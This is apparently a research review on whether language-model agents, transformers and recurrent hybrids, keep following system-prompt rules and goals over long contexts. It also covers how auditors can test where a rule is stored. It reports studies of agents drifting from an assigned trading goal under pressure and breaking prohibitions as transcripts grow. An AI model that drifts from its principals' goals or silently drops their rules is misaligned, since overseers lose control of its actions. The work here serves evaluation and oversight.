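To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 5% at one distance to 20% at another, a tester needs about 76 runs at each distance. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 runs at each.

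The runs have to differ meaningfully, because with deterministic decoding, repeating the same prompt 300 times produces nearly the same answer each time. Running many branches from one saved context takes little compute, but the branches share whatever is peculiar to that context. Using 300 different transcripts with one decision each is better than using 10 transcripts with 30 decisions each.

### Prohibitions and requirements

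*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) is the largest study of how well models follow rules as a conversation gets longer, with 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, an agent investigates a fault in a web application. At turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight rules, three of which require something in every response and five of which forbid something. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and a program checks all eight rules. In some trials the agent also has twenty extra tool descriptions in its context, about 10,000 tokens in all.

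Gamage recorded results for each rule in four models. For four of the rules, the table gives the percentage of reports that followed each one at turn 5 and at turn 25. Each figure comes from 30 trials without the extra tools.

| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Include the incident number | End with an audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
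| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 → 10 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 43 → 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the data support a narrower claim, that some prohibitions fail while models still appear to follow the requirements an overseer can see in every response. The figures for Mistral Large 3 fit Gamage's description. Across the four models, however, the decline comes mostly from the rule against bullet points, and compliance with the other prohibitions mostly stayed above 85%. Qwen 3.5 was unreliable on the audit tag from the start, and Nemotron followed two of the requirements better at turn 25 than at turn 5. Even the narrower claim is worrying, because "never send customer data outside the company" is also a prohibition.

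The difference may arise because models imitate their own earlier output. Each time a model includes the incident number, it adds another example to its context, whereas leaving out bullet points adds nothing as noticeable. Gamage instead favours the explanation that the policy file gets a shrinking share of attention as the context grows, but acknowledges that the design can't rule out self-imitation. Testing with a fixed transcript that contains no incident numbers would distinguish between the two explanations.

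The trials are also better evidence about one scenario than about agents in general, because they all follow the same script, with the same tool outputs and deterministic decoding. By Gamage's description, the random seed changes only the extra tool descriptions, so the 30 trials without those descriptions apparently repeat a single conversation, and the differences between them probably come from the servers. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage did not test whether a ban on disclosing passwords would fade at a similar rate.

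GPT-4o mini broke at least one of the eight rules in every trial at every depth. A tester who looked only at turn 25 might have concluded that it had forgotten the policy. A short-context control is therefore necessary to distinguish forgetting from a failure to follow the policy from the start.

### Goals in a trading simulation

A goal is harder to test than a format rule because an agent can pursue it in many ways. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal pursuit by having agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and the available stocks served either that goal or a competing one. The goal drift score is how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that serve the goal falls compared with a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure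 and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds. The agents received news articles and stakeholder emails that encouraged them to pursue the competing goal but never ordered them to change. When the system prompt only instructed an agent to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's one and only goal.

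In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. All the agents drifted more after longer profit phases, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly did so even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. It never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. If those runs were independent, its rate of wrong purchases, averaged over the conditions, would be below about 1.2%. But the runs reused 20 seeds, and 20 runs without a wrong purchase would put the rate only below about 14%. The agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought the wrong stocks, so a test that counted only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

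To separate the effect of distance from that of content, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift fell sharply for nearly all the models. When they instead kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. This suggests the agents were continuing a pattern in their context rather than losing a distant goal, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. For a recurrent model that uses the delta rule, the first control would need varied but irrelevant text instead of a repeated token.

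Later models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 10 seeds each. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had the models continue for 10 steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal.

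In the version with a temporary goal, most models recognised that the goal had changed and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks, so the failures were often not failures of memory. Unclear instructions may also cause some apparent drift. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly included current holdings in the budget. A tester should therefore check that the final task has one correct answer under the rule, and that the model gives that answer in a short context.

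### How a prompt's influence fades in transformers

An attention layer keeps every entry of an old instruction, so the entries don't decay as a recurrent state does. The instruction can still lose influence because it shares attention with more and more text. If a prompt has P tokens, t tokens follow it, and attention is uniform, the prompt's share is P/(P + t). A 30-token rule followed by 200,000 tokens then gets 0.015% of the attention.

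Trained attention gives some tokens much more weight than others. If each token of the rule scores 5 points higher than every other token before the softmax, it gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token, and the rule's share of attention becomes 2.2%. With a lead of 10 points, the share is 77%. An attention layer can therefore still attend strongly to the rule in a very long context if its query matches the rule well enough.

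*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) bounds how much a prompt of P tokens can affect a transformer's final layer after t more tokens. If all attention scores lie between −B and B, each of the P + t tokens adds at least e⁻ᴮ to the softmax's denominator, and each prompt token adds at most eᴮ to the numerator. The prompt's share of attention is therefore at most Pe²ᴮ/(P + t), which falls as 1/t once t is much larger than P. Later tokens can also absorb some of the prompt's content and pass it on, but Xiang proves that in a network of L layers this adds only logarithmic factors. The prompt's effect on the final layer is then at most a constant times P(L + ln t)ᴸ⁻¹/t. The proof assumes ordinary softmax attention and excludes linear attention and recurrent states.

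In trained models the constant is so large that the bound has no practical use at the lengths Xiang tested, so the measurements are more informative. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and measured the distance between the resulting internal vectors. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this distance shrank roughly as t⁻ᵅ, where t is the length of the shared text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. With α = 0.6, making the text ten times longer leaves about a quarter of the distance. The measurements covered at most about 2,000 tokens.

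Power-law decay is much slower than the decay in a single recurrent head. When the later text grows from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, the share of uniform attention on the prompt falls by half. In a head with a constant gate of 0.9999, what remains of a write from the prompt shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. An auditor can't infer the mechanism from the shape of a compliance curve, because a mixture of fast and slow recurrent heads can also produce a curve that resembles a power law.

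Xiang's method needs only a model's internal vectors, so a tester could apply it to a hybrid even though the theorem doesn't cover hybrids. The method measures influence in general, so behaviour still needs a separate test. In freely generated text, for example, a classifier could often identify the language of the original prompt after 512 tokens, although the prompt's direct influence on the model kept fading. The earlier output kept the model writing in that language, much as earlier incident numbers may have led Gamage's agents to keep including them.

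### Lost or outweighed

If an agent was told to get approval before emailing suppliers and later emails one without it, the agent may no longer have the rule in any usable form. Or it may still have the rule, but an impatient user, a hundred examples of unapproved emails or the model's default behaviour may have more influence on the decision. The two cases need different remedies, and a few extra runs are usually enough to distinguish them.

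| Change to the test | If the instruction is lost | If later context outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rule in a separate branch | The answer is no better than in the control without the rule | The model states the rule |
| Replace pressure and contrary examples with neutral text of the same length | Violations continue | Violations mostly stop |
| Add "follow your standing instructions" without repeating them | Little changes | Compliance rises |
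| Change a detail, such as a payment limit of 5,000 or 8,000 euros | Behaviour is the same for both limits | Behaviour shifts with the limit, at least in some runs |
| Repeat the full rule just before the task | Compliance returns | Compliance may return only in part |

The payment limit is especially useful because the test doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. If agents with the lower limit ask about a 6,000-euro payment more often than agents with the higher one, the limit must have influenced the decision through some form of memory. If the rates are equal, the limit has been lost or has no effect, even if the agent is still generally careful about payments.

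A vague reminder can also help when the agent hasn't connected the rule to the situation. In that case nothing is outweighing the rule, so removing the pressure makes no difference. Telling the agent that the recipient works for another company, without mentioning the rule, would help identify this failure.

In most of the transformer results, the instruction seems to be outweighed by other context rather than lost. Arike and colleagues' agents drifted much less when meaningless text of equal length replaced the contrary examples. Xiang provides more direct evidence by increasing attention to the prompt's tokens inside the model. A small Qwen2.5 model instructed to answer only in French stayed entirely in French in 31% of long outputs without the increase and 94% with it. The instruction had therefore been available all along, although the extra attention also made models more likely to write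 about the instruction itself.

The software around a model can drop an instruction before the model receives it. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves only the relevant parts of a long conversation and keeps standing instructions in a separate store. Without that store, the system's instruction adherence score fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A rule such as "start every reply with O" rarely resembles the current question, so a search by topic can leave it out of the prompt. Before attributing a failure to the model's memory, a tester should confirm that the instruction was in the text the model received.

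In a recurrent state, the difference between a rule being lost and being outweighed is a matter of degree. Even before a decaying rule vanishes, it can become too faint relative to the crosstalk to influence the readout. Amplifying the readout would amplify the crosstalk too. A better query can still recover a rule that has survived moderately well, but not one that has almost completely decayed.

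### Few tests on recurrent models

The table shows how little of this evidence comes from models with recurrent layers.

| Study | What the model had to retain | Length | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | A trading goal | Over 100,000 tokens | Closed models, layers undisclosed |
| Menon and colleagues | A trading goal | About 50 steps | Qwen3-235B is a transformer; the others are closed |
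| Gamage | Eight formatting rules | Up to about 35,000 tokens | Qwen 3.5 is a hybrid, and Nemotron 3 Super probably is; Llama 3.3 is a transformer |
| Zhu and Yuan | One standing constraint | 12 turns, with smaller tests up to 50 | Mostly closed models; no recurrent layers reported |
| Kruthof | A research brief | 6 turns | Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-235B are transformers; the others are closed |
| Xiang | Prompt content and language | About 2,000 tokens | All transformers |
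| Afendulev and colleagues | A language or persona | Short prompts | Two hybrids |

Gamage doesn't report architectures. Afendulev and colleagues describe Qwen3.5 as having three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and the later Nemotron-3.5-Super combines Mamba-2 with attention. Gamage's figures for Qwen 3.5 therefore come closest to testing whether a hybrid keeps following an instruction as the distance from it grows. They don't show any effect of the recurrent layers, because Mistral Large 3 lost the rule against bullet points in much the same way, and the models differ in size, training and architecture.

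Long-context evaluations of hybrids usually don't test whether instructions still govern behaviour. *Priming* (2026), which converts trained transformers into hybrids, tests whether the converted models can retrieve and combine information from long inputs. Its best 8-billion-parameter hybrids scored within 1.7 points of a comparable transformer. That is encouraging for document search, but an agent that can find a sentence in a long file may still break a rule from its system prompt.

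The same models would be suitable for testing whether compliance falls faster in a hybrid than in a transformer. Each is a trained transformer with half of its attention layers replaced by recurrent ones, and it goes through the same instruction tuning as the transformer it is compared with. The experiment would run both on identical transcripts, with the rule at four distances and about 435 runs at each. No such experiment appears to have been published, so we don't yet know whether the fading that theory predicts in recurrent heads makes a deployed hybrid comply less often than a transformer.

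## Separating what the recurrent state carries from what attention carries

Suppose a hybrid agent has read 200,000 tokens and still follows a rule to ask before emailing an outside supplier. Its KV cache has an entry for every token of the rule, so the attention layers could have supplied the rule even if the recurrent state had lost it. To find out which memory the behaviour depends on, a tester has to change one and leave the other unchanged.

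### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Afendulev and colleagues separate what the recurrent state and the KV cache carry with a procedure they call split-prefill. The prompt is a context containing the instruction or facts, followed by a question. The model reads the context once, and the tester saves both memories. The model then processes the same question three times: with both memories, with the KV cache and an empty recurrent state, and with the recurrent state and an empty KV cache. The attention and recurrent layers process the question normally in every run, so any difference between runs comes from what they kept of the context. An auditor should add a run with neither memory to show what the model does without the context.

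Each recurrent layer's short convolution stores its last few inputs, which have to stay with the state. In a sparse-attention model, the small keys that the selector uses to choose tokens belong with the KV cache. If the tester keeps the cache, the question takes the positions right after the context. If the tester drops the cache, the question starts at position zero, because padding the gap with blank keys would give the attention layers something to attend to. The tester should also save the state at full precision. Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, found that rounding Kimi-Linear's states from 32 bits to 16 measurably changed its predictions.

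The most serious error is to feed in the whole question at once when testing a saved state. Many public implementations of recurrent layers use a saved state only when the next input is a single token. Otherwise the layer starts from zero without warning, and the state wrongly appears to have held nothing. Afendulev and colleagues found that replacing one model's saved state with zeros made no difference to its output scores when they fed in the whole question at once, but changed a score by as much as 12.1 when they fed it in one token at a time. They run this check on every model before recording any results. A run in which the recurrent state and the attention cache both come from the same context can't replace the check, because the cache alone may produce the right answers.

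To repeat the test at several points in a session, the tester needs a saved copy of the recurrent state for each point, but a single KV cache can be truncated to any of them. *Tandem* (2026) describes a hybrid with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, in which the state takes 50.25 MiB and the cache takes 32 KiB per token. A hundred saved states would take 5.3 GB, compared with 6.6 GB for one cache of 200,000 tokens.

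### Facts through the cache, language through the state

Afendulev and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3.5-4B, which alternates Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs Mamba and attention side by side in every layer. In two tasks, the model had to return an exact item, either the value for a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or the element at a given position in a list of 4 to 10. In the third, the context contained an instruction such as "answer only in French" and the question was in a different language. In the fourth, the context described a persona, such as a pirate, and a separate language model judged whether the reply to a neutral question matched it.

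| Task | Model | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a key | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Value for a key | Falcon-H1-3B | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Item in a list | Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Item in a list | Falcon-H1-3B | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Language | Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Language | Falcon-H1-3B | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Persona | Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 14% | 49% |
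| Persona | Falcon-H1-3B | 71% | 6% | 28% |

With the attention cache alone, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at exact lookup, and with the recurrent state alone they got nothing right. For language, they did well with the state alone and poorly with the cache alone. Persona followed the same pattern as language but less clearly, since Falcon-H1-3B lost more than half of its persona score with the state alone.

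With only the cache, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B could often report the language instruction, but they followed it only when they had the state. When asked which language to answer in, the 4B model with only the cache gave the language's English name in 50% of cases, and the 9B model did so in 90%. With the state alone, they usually gave the language's name in that language, for example "Français". This is weak evidence that the models can report the instruction from the state, because a model already answering in French would probably say the same. The test covered only 20 languages, and Falcon-H1-3B didn't show the same clear contrast.

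A model doesn't normally run with an empty recurrent state and a full attention cache, because the two develop together, so some of the failures may come from general disruption. Kvedaras and Rasymas saw such an effect when they gave Kimi-Linear an attention cache translated from another model. Its predictions on ordinary chat diverged from normal by 0.344 with an empty recurrent state, and by 0.082 when they also reconstructed the state. Disruption can't fully explain Afendulev and colleagues' results, since Qwen3.5-4B answered dictionary questions well without its state.

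### Familiar words that were never there

The state does keep some information about the words in a context. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether the exact word "sleep" had appeared. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly said yes to 87% of the related words and 10% of the unrelated ones. With only the cache, it never made this mistake. Falcon-H1-3B wrongly said yes to 45% of the related words and almost none of the unrelated ones.

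A second test recombined parts of words. For example, the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question was about "sunlight". Using only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of these recombinations. When the list contained only one of the two parts, it accepted 18% or 5%, depending on which part was present. Falcon-H1-3B accepted 15% when both parts were present, and 6% or 4% when only one was. So the state seems to hold evidence about meanings and parts of words without reliably recording which parts belonged together.

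The effect is less specific in a larger model. With only its state, Qwen3.5-27B accepted 52% of the recombinations, but it accepted about as many when just one part had been in the list. It also accepted only 48% of the words that had been in the first kind of list. An auditor should be wary of yes-or-no questions about what a state contains, such as "Was there a rule about outside email?", and should always also ask about similar rules that were never in the context.

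### Swapping the state between contexts

For the state swap, Afendulev and colleagues wrote pairs of contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. They combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other and asked about a key that both dictionaries contained. In at least 99% of cases, both Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B gave the value from the cache's context in the language specified in the state's context. The same held when the two contexts exchanged roles. This is the best evidence that attention carries the dictionary values and the recurrent state carries the language instruction, because neither memory is empty, both come from normal reading, and a single reply shows the influence of each.

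The result also holds in some larger models. The value and the language both followed their expected sources in 95% to 96% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and at least 98% for Kimi-Linear-48B. But the split weakens as the Falcon models get larger, and the 34-billion-parameter version produced the expected combination in only about 72% of cases. It followed the language instruction 41% of the time with the state alone and 25% with the cache alone. For persona, the cache did better than the state, at 33% against 18%. An auditor therefore has to run the swap on each model, even if another model from the same family has already passed it.

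For the email agent, the tester would prepare two contexts with system prompts of equal length, one containing the rule about outside email and the other containing an unrelated rule in its place. The same transcript follows both prompts. Suppose the agent asks first in 90% of runs when the recurrent state and the attention cache both come from the context with the rule, 70% when only the state does, 35% when only the cache does, and 20% when neither does. The state alone then adds 50 percentage points to the 20% baseline, and the cache alone adds 15.

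A swap just before the decision shows where the rule's influence is at that moment, but not which memory preserved it, because either kind of layer can pass part of the rule to the other, which then stores it again, while the agent reads. To find that out, the tester can make the swap right after the system prompt and let the model read the whole transcript with the mixed memories. If the agent still asks when only the early state came from the context with the rule, the rule must have survived through that state, even if attention layers stored part of it later.

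### Removing attention

Other experiments support the claim that exact retrieval depends on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. The models had to find a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of other text. With all attention heads off while the models wrote their answers, accuracy was 0%, and repeating the context and the question didn't help. Jamba retrieved almost perfectly with only about 15% of its heads on.

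Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but their method can't establish that. Switching off attention removes the cache and also everything the attention layers do with the current text. Jamba scored about 42 points lower without attention on MMLU, a set of exam questions. RecurrentGemma is also a poor guide to matrix memories, because its state is a vector whose numbers are each updated separately, with no keys for a query to match.

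Results from removing whole groups of layers are even harder to interpret and give little evidence of what any component remembers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed either all the recurrent layers or all the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its average score over five benchmarks fell to about 20% in both cases, as it did when they removed the same number of random layers. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without attention and to 268,337 without the recurrent layers, but removing 18 random layers raised it even more than removing the 18 recurrent ones.

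In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) replaced memories instead of removing them, and found that recurrent layers can sometimes retrieve information. The model read that a ball belonged to Alice and that Alice was in the garden, and had to say where the ball was. At the last token, they replaced the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, so Alice was in the kitchen. No later attention layer could have looked up the answer.

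In four of seven hybrids, the replacement raised the odds of "kitchen" relative to "garden", by a factor of 2.7 in the most affected model, Nemotron-H. In two models where the researchers also moved the facts to different lines, the answer followed the person's name more than the position of the fact. These states therefore work at least partly as associative memories. But the effect was usually too weak to change the model's first choice, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. Two other hybrids with the same type of matrix memory showed no effect, so having such a memory doesn't guarantee that a model retrieves from it.

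### The state helps to choose what attention looks up

The recurrent state also affects retrieval indirectly, because recurrent layers change the vector from which the next attention layer computes its query. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied this in Qwen3.5-9B with dictionaries of eight pairs. They ran two prompts, with the same dictionary but different questions, up to the second-to-last token. They then copied from one prompt to the other the states of three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that first retrieves the answer.

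When the researchers copied the states of three recurrent layers from another prompt, the model answered that prompt's question in 99% of cases, although its own question was still in the context. Copying the states of the other groups of recurrent layers they tried had no effect. The three layers mainly affected the query. The attention layer ranked the right entry first in only about half of the prompts when the researchers computed the query without these layers, but it did so in every prompt when they computed the dictionary's keys without them.

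When the researchers removed the contribution of these three layers instead, accuracy stayed at 100%. Attention on the right entry in the next attention layer fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. An auditor who relied on removal would have concluded that the three layers didn't matter, even though they normally determine what the model retrieves. In Qwen3.5-27B, no single group of recurrent layers could redirect the answer, but copying the outputs of five groups together redirected 98% of answers.

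In these tests, the state carried the subject of a question the model had read a few tokens earlier, so the tests don't show that a state can keep a search target over 200,000 tokens. But they show that an intact cache isn't enough. If the state no longer leads the attention layers to search for the email rule, the rule can stay in the cache without affecting the agent's decision.

This may also explain part of the language result. A dictionary question names the key, so the recurrent layers can help build the right query even if they start from an empty state. A question such as "How are you?" gives no hint that there is a language instruction to look up. When the question is about the language itself, the model can often find the instruction in the cache. Retrieval from the cache might therefore depend more on whether the current text points to the stored content than on whether that content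 is a fact or an instruction. A task that mentions an outside email address points to a rule about outside email, so the cache could contribute more there than it did for "answer only in French". A state swap with such a rule would test this, but none of these studies includes one.

### Policy in other hybrids

Kvedaras and Rasymas provide some independent evidence that the state carries habits of response. They moved conversations from Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B by copying the recurrent states and translating the attention cache with learned linear maps, so the second model did not have to read the conversations itself. On one question-answering test, Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers with a space. Qwen3.8 never does so on its own, but it did in 28% of its answers after the transfer. The habit disappeared when they added a correction that made the copied states more like Qwen3.8's own.

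In the opposite direction, Qwen3.5 refused to reveal an access code in 6 of 100 tests, which it never did after reading the same text itself. Qwen3.8 refused in 2. The refusals are weaker evidence that the state carried the habit, because they appeared only with the correction, not with a plain copy of the state. The results also cover only two habits in one pair of models.

Results on learning from examples suggest the opposite. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for the heads that tell a model which task a set of examples demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged each head's output over prompts with examples, then added these averages to the same heads in prompts without examples. In the hybrid models Hymba and Zamba2, this improved performance substantially for attention heads but only slightly for Mamba heads.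 On tasks that required understanding a passage, adding the Mamba averages made performance worse.

A task inferred from examples resembles an instruction, since it determines how the model responds to what comes next. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that attention stores facts and the recurrent state stores policy. However, the method was designed for attention heads and changes what a head returns at one token, not what its state contains. It may miss an influence spread over many recurrent heads.

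### Long-range recall after fine-tuning

Even if an audit finds that a rule survives through attention, later training can change this. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took hybrids that had been converted from transformers and fine-tuned them on worked mathematical solutions, a common way to improve reasoning. In one test that required finding an item hidden in 256,000 tokens, fine-tuning reduced HypeNet-9B's accuracy from 67.2% to 9.4%. At 32,000 tokens its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 89.0%, so the model had lost recall specifically over long distances. The largest losses were in the harder retrieval tests, while accuracy on the easiest one stayed close to 100%.

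Zhou and colleagues trace the loss to the matrices that compute queries and keys in the attention layers. Each step in a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. Using a simplified model of such text, Zhou and colleagues prove that the training signal for attention between two tokens shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. Training therefore adjusts queries and keys mainly for nearby text.

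Restoring the query and key matrices from before fine-tuning, and leaving everything else as fine-tuned, recovered part of the lost accuracy. HypeNet-9B's accuracy at 128,000 tokens had fallen from 72.4% to 17.4%, and restoring the matrices raised it to 44.0%. Its average score on a mathematics test fell only from 39.8% to 37.6%. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't cause the problem, and at 256,000 tokens it raised accuracy from 67.2% to 78.4%.

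The experiments covered converted hybrids, so models such as Qwen3.5, which had recurrent layers from the start of training, may respond differently. The experiments also measured retrieval, not whether the models followed early instructions. If the recurrent state carries an instruction, the model might keep following it after losing the ability to quote it. An auditor could check this by repeating the state swap before and after fine-tuning.

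### Exact pairs and diffuse influence

Qwen3.5-27B recalled none of the dictionary values when it had only its recurrent state. The dictionaries had at most 30 pairs, and by the S/36 rule each recurrent layer could learn to recall about 22,000, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure. A more likely reason is that attention was always available for lookup during training, so the recurrent layers had little need to learn it.

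Different training can make the recurrent state carry more of the information. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrid models and cleared their KV cache at regular intervals, so the models had to answer from the recurrent state. In one task, a model read four strings of 24 bits and later had to give the first bit each string would have after several updates by a fixed rule. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of updates rose, although the amount to remember stayed the same. Letting the model process the context several times before clearing the cache improved accuracy. The amount of computation used to form the memory therefore limited accuracy in this task, and capacity formulas don't include it.

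The theory also has little bearing on language and persona instructions, because it counts separate pairs that a matching query can return. An instruction such as "answer only in French" must have the same effect on almost every later token. Storing it takes little information, about 4 bits to choose among 18 languages, but it works only if many different queries can retrieve it.

Crosstalk could make that happen. Overlap between keys harms exact recall, but it also lets every query pick up the instruction. Suppose a head adds to its state without decay, and every query overlaps every stored key by 0.3. Ten tokens of the instruction all write the same value, a unit vector u that pushes the output towards French. Any later query then returns 10 × 0.3, or 3, along u. After n more writes with unrelated values, the noise along u is about 0.3√(n/d). With d = 128, the noise takes 12,800 writes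 to reach 3. A single key-value pair returns only 1 along its value, even when the query matches its key exactly, and the noise reaches that level after about 1,400 writes.

This simple mechanism wouldn't last under the delta rule. Each new key overlaps the direction that all the keys share, so each write erases part of what the head stored there. With a write strength of 0.5 and the same overlaps, the shared part halves about every four tokens, so even a short question would erase most of it. Since Qwen3.5 uses the delta rule and still followed the language instruction from its state alone, it probably stores the instruction more durably, perhaps in heads with weak writes or in directions that later keys rarely overlap.

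In an additive head, the influence also depends on later text having unrelated values. If the next 200,000 tokens are all in English, they may write values that push consistently towards English, which would add up much faster than random noise. The tests of language and persona used short contexts, so it is unknown how far the state's advantage extends.

A rule about outside email is harder to store in this way because it should change the agent's behaviour in only one situation, and a constant push on every output would affect the others too. A general tendency to be cautious could survive as a diffuse influence, but the condition "anyone outside the company" has to match particular situations, and an exception for the auditor has to match one person. Both depend on selective retrieval, and the capacity results are a better guide to that than the experiments on French.

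## Reading stored content directly from the state

A state swap can show that a rule affects the agent's behaviour through the recurrent state, but only in a task where the rule applies. An auditor who could read the state directly would be able to check for the rule without waiting for an outside email to trigger it. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the auditor would have to interpret 1,728 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, about 28 million in total.

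Comparing the agent's states with those from a context without the rule reveals little about their content if the comparison uses an overall measure, such as their size, their rank or the angle between them. This is because a large part of each state is nearly the same whatever the model has read.

### The state sink

Ma and colleagues call this part the state sink. It forms because the values a head stores have a large component in common. Let v̄ be the head's average value over ordinary text. Each new value is a multiple of v̄ plus a remainder perpendicular to it, v = ωv̄ + ε. The update rules are linear in the values, so the whole state splits the same way:

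S = v̄aᵀ + C

The first term is the sink. Its vector a is a running sum of keys, each weighted by its write strength and its ω, and reduced by the usual decay and erasure. The second term, C, is the content. It is the same kind of sum, with the remainders ε as values. The two terms are perpendicular, so their energies add to the energy of S.

The table gives the sink's share of the energy in five hybrids. The pooled figure is the sink's share of the energy summed over all heads. It is far above the median in Kimi-Linear and GLM-5.3-Flash because the heads with the most energy also have the largest sinks.

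| Model | Sink's share in the median head | Sink's share, all heads pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75% | 69% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 64% | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 70% | 99.7% |
| Kimi-Linear | 34% | 82% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24% | 86% |

For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 75% is lower than the 85% held by the median head's strongest direction, because that direction can vary with each state while v̄ is fixed in advance. On the value side, the strongest directions from unrelated prompts had a median absolute cosine of 0.92, and those from an ordinary prompt and random tokens had a median of 0.87. The median for two random directions is 0.06.

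The model still depends on the sink. When Ma and colleagues removed the sink from every head at the end of a prompt, the prediction loss on the following text rose by 0.073 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Loss rose by 0.067 when they removed the content instead, but by only 0.002 when they replaced the sink with its average over other prompts.

Because each head's readout is rescaled, a larger sink reduces the content's influence. In the median head, the sink's part of the readout is 2.3 times as long as the content's part, so after rescaling, the content makes up 1/√(1 + 2.3²), or 40%, of the length. If the sink's part doubled, the content would make up 21%, even if C stayed the same. An auditor who looks only at the content can miss a change that nearly halves its influence.

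Most of the state's content is recent. At each head's average decay, a write in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lasts about 17 tokens in the median head, at most 10 tokens in 41% of heads and more than 100 tokens in 28%. In the median head, 17 directions hold 99% of the content's energy, but a rule from 200,000 tokens ago could easily lie in the remaining 1%. An auditor should therefore save the full state, even though Ma and colleagues keep only the strongest directions to reduce memory use, with little loss on exams.

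### What norms, cosines and ranks miss

Suppose one head's state has an energy of 100, with 85 in the sink and 15 in the content. The email rule accounts for 1% of the content, or 0.15, and is perpendicular to the rest. The table compares this state with three others.

| Compared with | Change in norm | Cosine of the raw states | Cosine of the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated text with the same sink | None | 0.85 | 0 |
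| The same text after the rule is lost | −0.07% | 0.9992 | 0.995 |
| The same text with a sink 10% larger | +8.6% | 0.9995 | 1 |

The two contexts have no content in common, but their raw cosine of 0.85 might suggest that they share most of it. In a model where the sink holds 99.7% of the energy, the cosine would be 0.997. Losing the rule and enlarging the sink produce almost the same cosine, though only losing the rule removes stored content. The norm is even less useful, because enlarging the sink changes it over a hundred times more than losing the rule does.

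Subtracting the sink solves only part of the problem, because the contents still have a cosine of 0.995 after the rule is gone. A better method is to subtract the state of a run without the rule from the state of a matched run with it. In this example, the difference is exactly the rule's contribution.

States this similar occur in practice. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) gave unrelated sentences to a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and averaged each final state into a single vector. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the mean cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.9999. The first few numbers in the vectors for "The cat sat on the mat" and for a sentence about quantum entanglement differed only in the fourth decimal place.

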